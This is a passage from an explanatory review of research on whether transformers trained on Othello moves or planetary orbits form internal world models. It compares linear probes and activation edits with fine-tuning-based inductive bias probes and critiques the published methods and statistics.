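Other studies have found the board in different models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, which can't learn the board from labels as an ordinary probe can.

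### Changing the board inside the model

To test whether the model uses the board to choose its moves, Li and colleagues changed the hidden state while the model was running. They chose one square, such as a white one that they wanted to make black, and adjusted the hidden state x in small steps until the probe reported the altered board B′:

x′ = x − α ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x.

L measures how far the probe's output is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also take in unedited information from earlier moves.

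If the altered board has N legal moves, those should be the model's N most probable moves. Li and colleagues counted the illegal moves in the model's top N plus the legal moves missing from it. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit, because the model was still predicting moves for the old board, and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

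Li and colleagues trained the probe only on the contents of squares, not on which moves are legal. Yet the edits changed the model's predictions to the moves that were legal on the edited board. They should have had little effect if the probe were reading a by-product that the model ignores. The results on impossible boards also make it unlikely that the model was just recalling similar games. Together, the probe and the edits support the claim that the model uses its representation of the board, which the probe alone could not support.

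Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply by adding the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the hidden states. Changing a disc's colour this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

They also found a limit to this account. From about the middle of the game, the model often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, so it can't have worked out those moves from the complete board. Late in the game, most squares are full and most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But edits to the board still worked at that stage, with an average of 0.11 errors. The model therefore seems to combine the board with other methods.

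### Fine-tuning as a test for the board

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took a different approach. Any finite set of examples is compatible with many rules, and a learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some of these rules rather than others. If a model has learned to organise Othello games by their boards, they argue, it should also do so when it learns a new task from a few examples. Their *inductive bias probe* doesn't read hidden states at all. It works as follows:

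1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board always get the same label.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 labelled lists.
3. Use the fine-tuned model to predict labels for other lists.
4. Start again from the original model with new random labels, until there are 100 fine-tuned models.

The test doesn't ask whether the predictions are correct, because the labels of unseen boards are arbitrary. It asks whether the predictions depend on the board. Write φ(x) for the board that a list x leads to and m(x) for a fine-tuned model's prediction. The two scores are

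R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′) ),

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

R-IB is high if lists with the same board get the same prediction. D-IB is high if lists with different boards often get different predictions.

For example, suppose lists a₁ and a₂ lead to board A, and b₁ and b₂ lead to board B. There are two pairs with the same board and four with different boards. The table gives the scores for some possible predictions by a single fine-tuned model.

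| Predictions for a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model that always gives the same answer has a perfect R-IB, so both scores are necessary. With random labels, A and B will share a label about half the time, and even a perfect model will then give them the same prediction. Vafa and colleagues rescale the averages so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On this scale, a model that guesses at random should have an R-IB near 0 but a D-IB near 1.

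The test does give good scores in some cases, so a poor score on Othello isn't just a sign that the test never works. Vafa and colleagues also trained models on sequences of left and right steps along a short line, where the state is the current position. The scores were high when the line had few positions and fell as the number of positions grew.

### What pre-training did and didn't improve

Vafa and colleagues trained their own 12-layer Othello transformer on 20 million games. Its most probable move was legal 99.9% of the time. They compared it with a transformer fine-tuned from random weights. They also fine-tuned both on three ordinary functions of the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. The last three rows of the table give accuracy on these functions.

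| Measure | Untrained transformer | Pre-trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| R-IB | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| D-IB | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Colour with more discs (%) | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| Top or bottom half (%) | 85.5 | 96.5 |
| Edge squares (%) | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Pre-training on Othello didn't improve either of the transformer's two inductive bias scores, and it made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such models don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. But pre-training clearly helped with all three functions of the board.

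The data from Vafa and colleagues don't support using inductive bias scores to predict how well a model will learn new functions of the board. They say that models with better scores do better on these functions. They combine the two scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and report correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 across the models, without giving signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten models, five pre-trained and five untrained, gives nearly the same sizes, but all three are negative, so models with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate. One untrained model has an extreme ratio because its scores, 0.228 and 0.990, are close to those of random guessing, but all three correlations stay negative without it.

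The way the test treats boards may explain part of the conflict. Discs never leave the board, so two lists that lead to the same board must contain the same moves in a different order. A learner that ignored order would have a perfect R-IB even if it had learned nothing about flipping discs. An untrained transformer may come fairly close to ignoring order, since its hidden states partly mix the moves together regardless of order. If so, its high scores are weak evidence that it represents the board.

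Random labels also require a model to treat two boards as unrelated even if they differ by a single disc. A model with a good representation of the individual squares tends to give similar boards similar answers. This tendency is sensible for learning which colour has more discs, but it lowers D-IB.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models may organise games by the set of legal next moves rather than by the exact board. Pre-training only required the models to predict that set, and many different boards allow the same moves.

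To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The pre-trained transformer scored 0.458 on pairs with the same moves and 0.625 on pairs with different moves. It was more likely to give two boards the same label if they allowed the same moves, and the other four types of model showed the same pattern. But boards with the same legal moves probably also have more squares in common, which could explain part of the difference. Comparing pairs that differ in the same number of squares would help to separate the effect of legal moves from the effect of shared squares.

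Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned pre-trained models to output the whole board. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. They describe the models as recovering "enough of" the board to calculate legal moves.

### Planets without a law of gravity

The same paper contains a more famous experiment, on planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses around the sun, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also answers other questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet:

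F = G m₁m₂ / r².

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The input was a sequence of positions, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A planet moves little between observations, so predicting no movement at all would also give a high R². But the model's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from that baseline.

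The inductive bias probe used 100 synthetic datasets of 100 examples each, with labels that were linear functions of the *state* in Newton's theory (the masses and the relative positions and velocities). The transformer was fine-tuned on each dataset, and its predictions were compared with those of an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state as input. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

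They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training data. The predictions were poor, while an oracle with the same number of examples did well. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found the right law all five times for the oracle.

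Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because each sample consisted of 1,000 random points from the same test set, with predictions from the same fine-tuned model. If no short formula fits the predictions well, the program may choose a different poorly fitting one each time. The result shows that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that the model contains five laws or switches between them.

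The force on a planet also depends on its mass, which the oracle is given but the transformer has to infer from the planet's positions. Those positions reveal very little about mass, because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. In the solar-system test, they rescaled the forces on each planet to remove the effect of its mass. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal the masses, and it still did badly.

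In a small prompting test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to predict the rest without being told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Much stronger models have appeared since.

### Other ways of training on orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in how the model receives positions. Each of the 7,000 values of a coordinate is a separate token with its own random starting vector, so at first the model has no information about which values are close together. They trained a linear probe on the token vectors of the model that Vafa and colleagues released. The probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and in the recovered coordinates a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. They call the poor map a "deal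 breaker" because calculating a force requires accurate distances.

That overstates it a little, because later layers may have a more accurate map than the token vectors do. The model could hardly predict positions so accurately if its only spatial information were that imprecise.

Liu and colleagues then trained new models that take in coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and varied how many past positions each model could use. The table gives the approximate R² of their best linear probes.

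| Past positions available | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model seems to work more like Kepler when given a long history, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve, and more like Newton when given only two positions. The long history also gave more accurate predictions, so aiming for accurate predictions doesn't favor using forces. An ellipse is a compact and accurate description of an orbit, so a model can lack Newton's law and still have more than a collection of unrelated tricks.

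The probe for forces is less convincing than its score suggests. For a short time step Δt, a planet's acceleration is approximately

( r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt) ) / Δt²,

and in these simulations the acceleration is the force per unit of mass. So once a model has the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, the force is roughly a weighted sum of the three. A linear probe could read it even if the model had no separate representation of force. Liu and colleagues also didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so they don't show that their "Newtonian" model would learn to predict forces from a few examples.

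Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained orbit models of about the same size as the original to predict the next token, with various additional objectives. One objective, which used no information about forces or masses, rewarded the model when the change in its hidden state could be predicted from a planet's movement. They then fine-tuned each model on 25 force values per orbit. The new objective helped some versions of the model learn forces, depending on how they represented positions. Poor force predictions after fine-tuning therefore result partly from particular training choices and are not an inevitable result of learning to predict the next position.

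### When a model has a map but can't extend it

A model can also fail to transfer something it demonstrably represents. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on seven tasks involving 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or saying whether two lines between cities cross. The cities had arbitrary code names, and the models never received their coordinates, but a recognisable map of the world appeared in the models' hidden states.

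Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and taught them to the model by fine-tuning it on a single task, mixed with some of the original data. After fine-tuning on a task about angles, the model could also use the new cities in other tasks to a significant extent, but after fine-tuning on a task about distances, it could use them only for distances. Park also found that a model could learn the new cities properly if they were in the training data from the start.

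Both fine-tuning runs began with the same weights and therefore the same map. The run on distances failed because of how fine-tuning changed those weights. If we had seen only that run, we might have concluded that the model had no shared map to add cities to. A bad score after fine-tuning is therefore as ambiguous as a good one after repair, and can't by itself show that the original model lacked a structure.

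The settings of the Othello test also affect its results. With 10 labelled lists instead of 100, the pre-trained transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363. With 500 lists, the scores were 0.578 and 0.853. Changing the number of fine-tuning steps between 50 and 500 had much less effect. Vafa and colleagues don't report these variations for the untrained transformer, so the two transformers can be compared at only one setting. They also don't report how the learning rate affects these scores, although Jain and colleagues found that it can determine whether fine-tuning changes a model's existing computation or only adds to it.

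Probing and later training sometimes agree. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes, and trained some of them to predict the cube's state as well. This improved the accuracy of probes for the cube's state and the effect of edits. With the amount of fine-tuning held fixed, probe accuracy strongly predicted how much reinforcement learning then improved the model. However, the later training was for the same task of solving cubes, rather than for a new task such as attaching arbitrary labels to cube positions.

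### How both Othello results can be true

The probes and edits test how a model with fixed weights chooses legal moves, while the inductive bias probe tests how the weights change when the model learns an unrelated task from 100 examples. A model can use its representation of the board to choose moves even if fine-tuning doesn't use that representation to learn the new task.

Fine-tuning adjusts whatever reduces the errors on its examples most quickly. The label presumably has to come from the final hidden state, which pre-training used only to predict the next move, so information about legal moves must be easy to extract there. The board is still mostly available there too, but in Li and colleagues' model the nonlinear probe's error rose from 1.7% at the seventh layer to 4.6% at the eighth. It would be natural for fine-tuning to rely on legal moves even if earlier layers had worked them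 out from the board.

The linear probe in Nanda and colleagues' experiment correctly identified 99.6% of squares, including many that can't have affected the next move. So the claim that a model recovers only enough of the board to find the legal moves can't mean, for this model, that the rest of the board was missing. But if the errors were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would mean that only about 77% of boards were completely right. A model could therefore represent squares very well and still often fail a test that depends on the exact board.

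The two groups also studied different models, with 8 and 12 layers. The models had the same kind of training data and both nearly always chose legal moves, so it would be surprising if only one of them represented the board. Checking this directly would take little compute. One could train a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" on the 12-layer model, then train new probes on each of its fine-tuned copies. If the board is hard to decode even before fine-tuning, the two models do differ. If it is easy to decode before and hard afterwards, fine-tuning damaged the representation. If it is easy both times, fine-tuning left the representation in place and the model learned the labels some other way. Editing the board representation in the fine-tuned copies would show whether their predicted labels depend on it.
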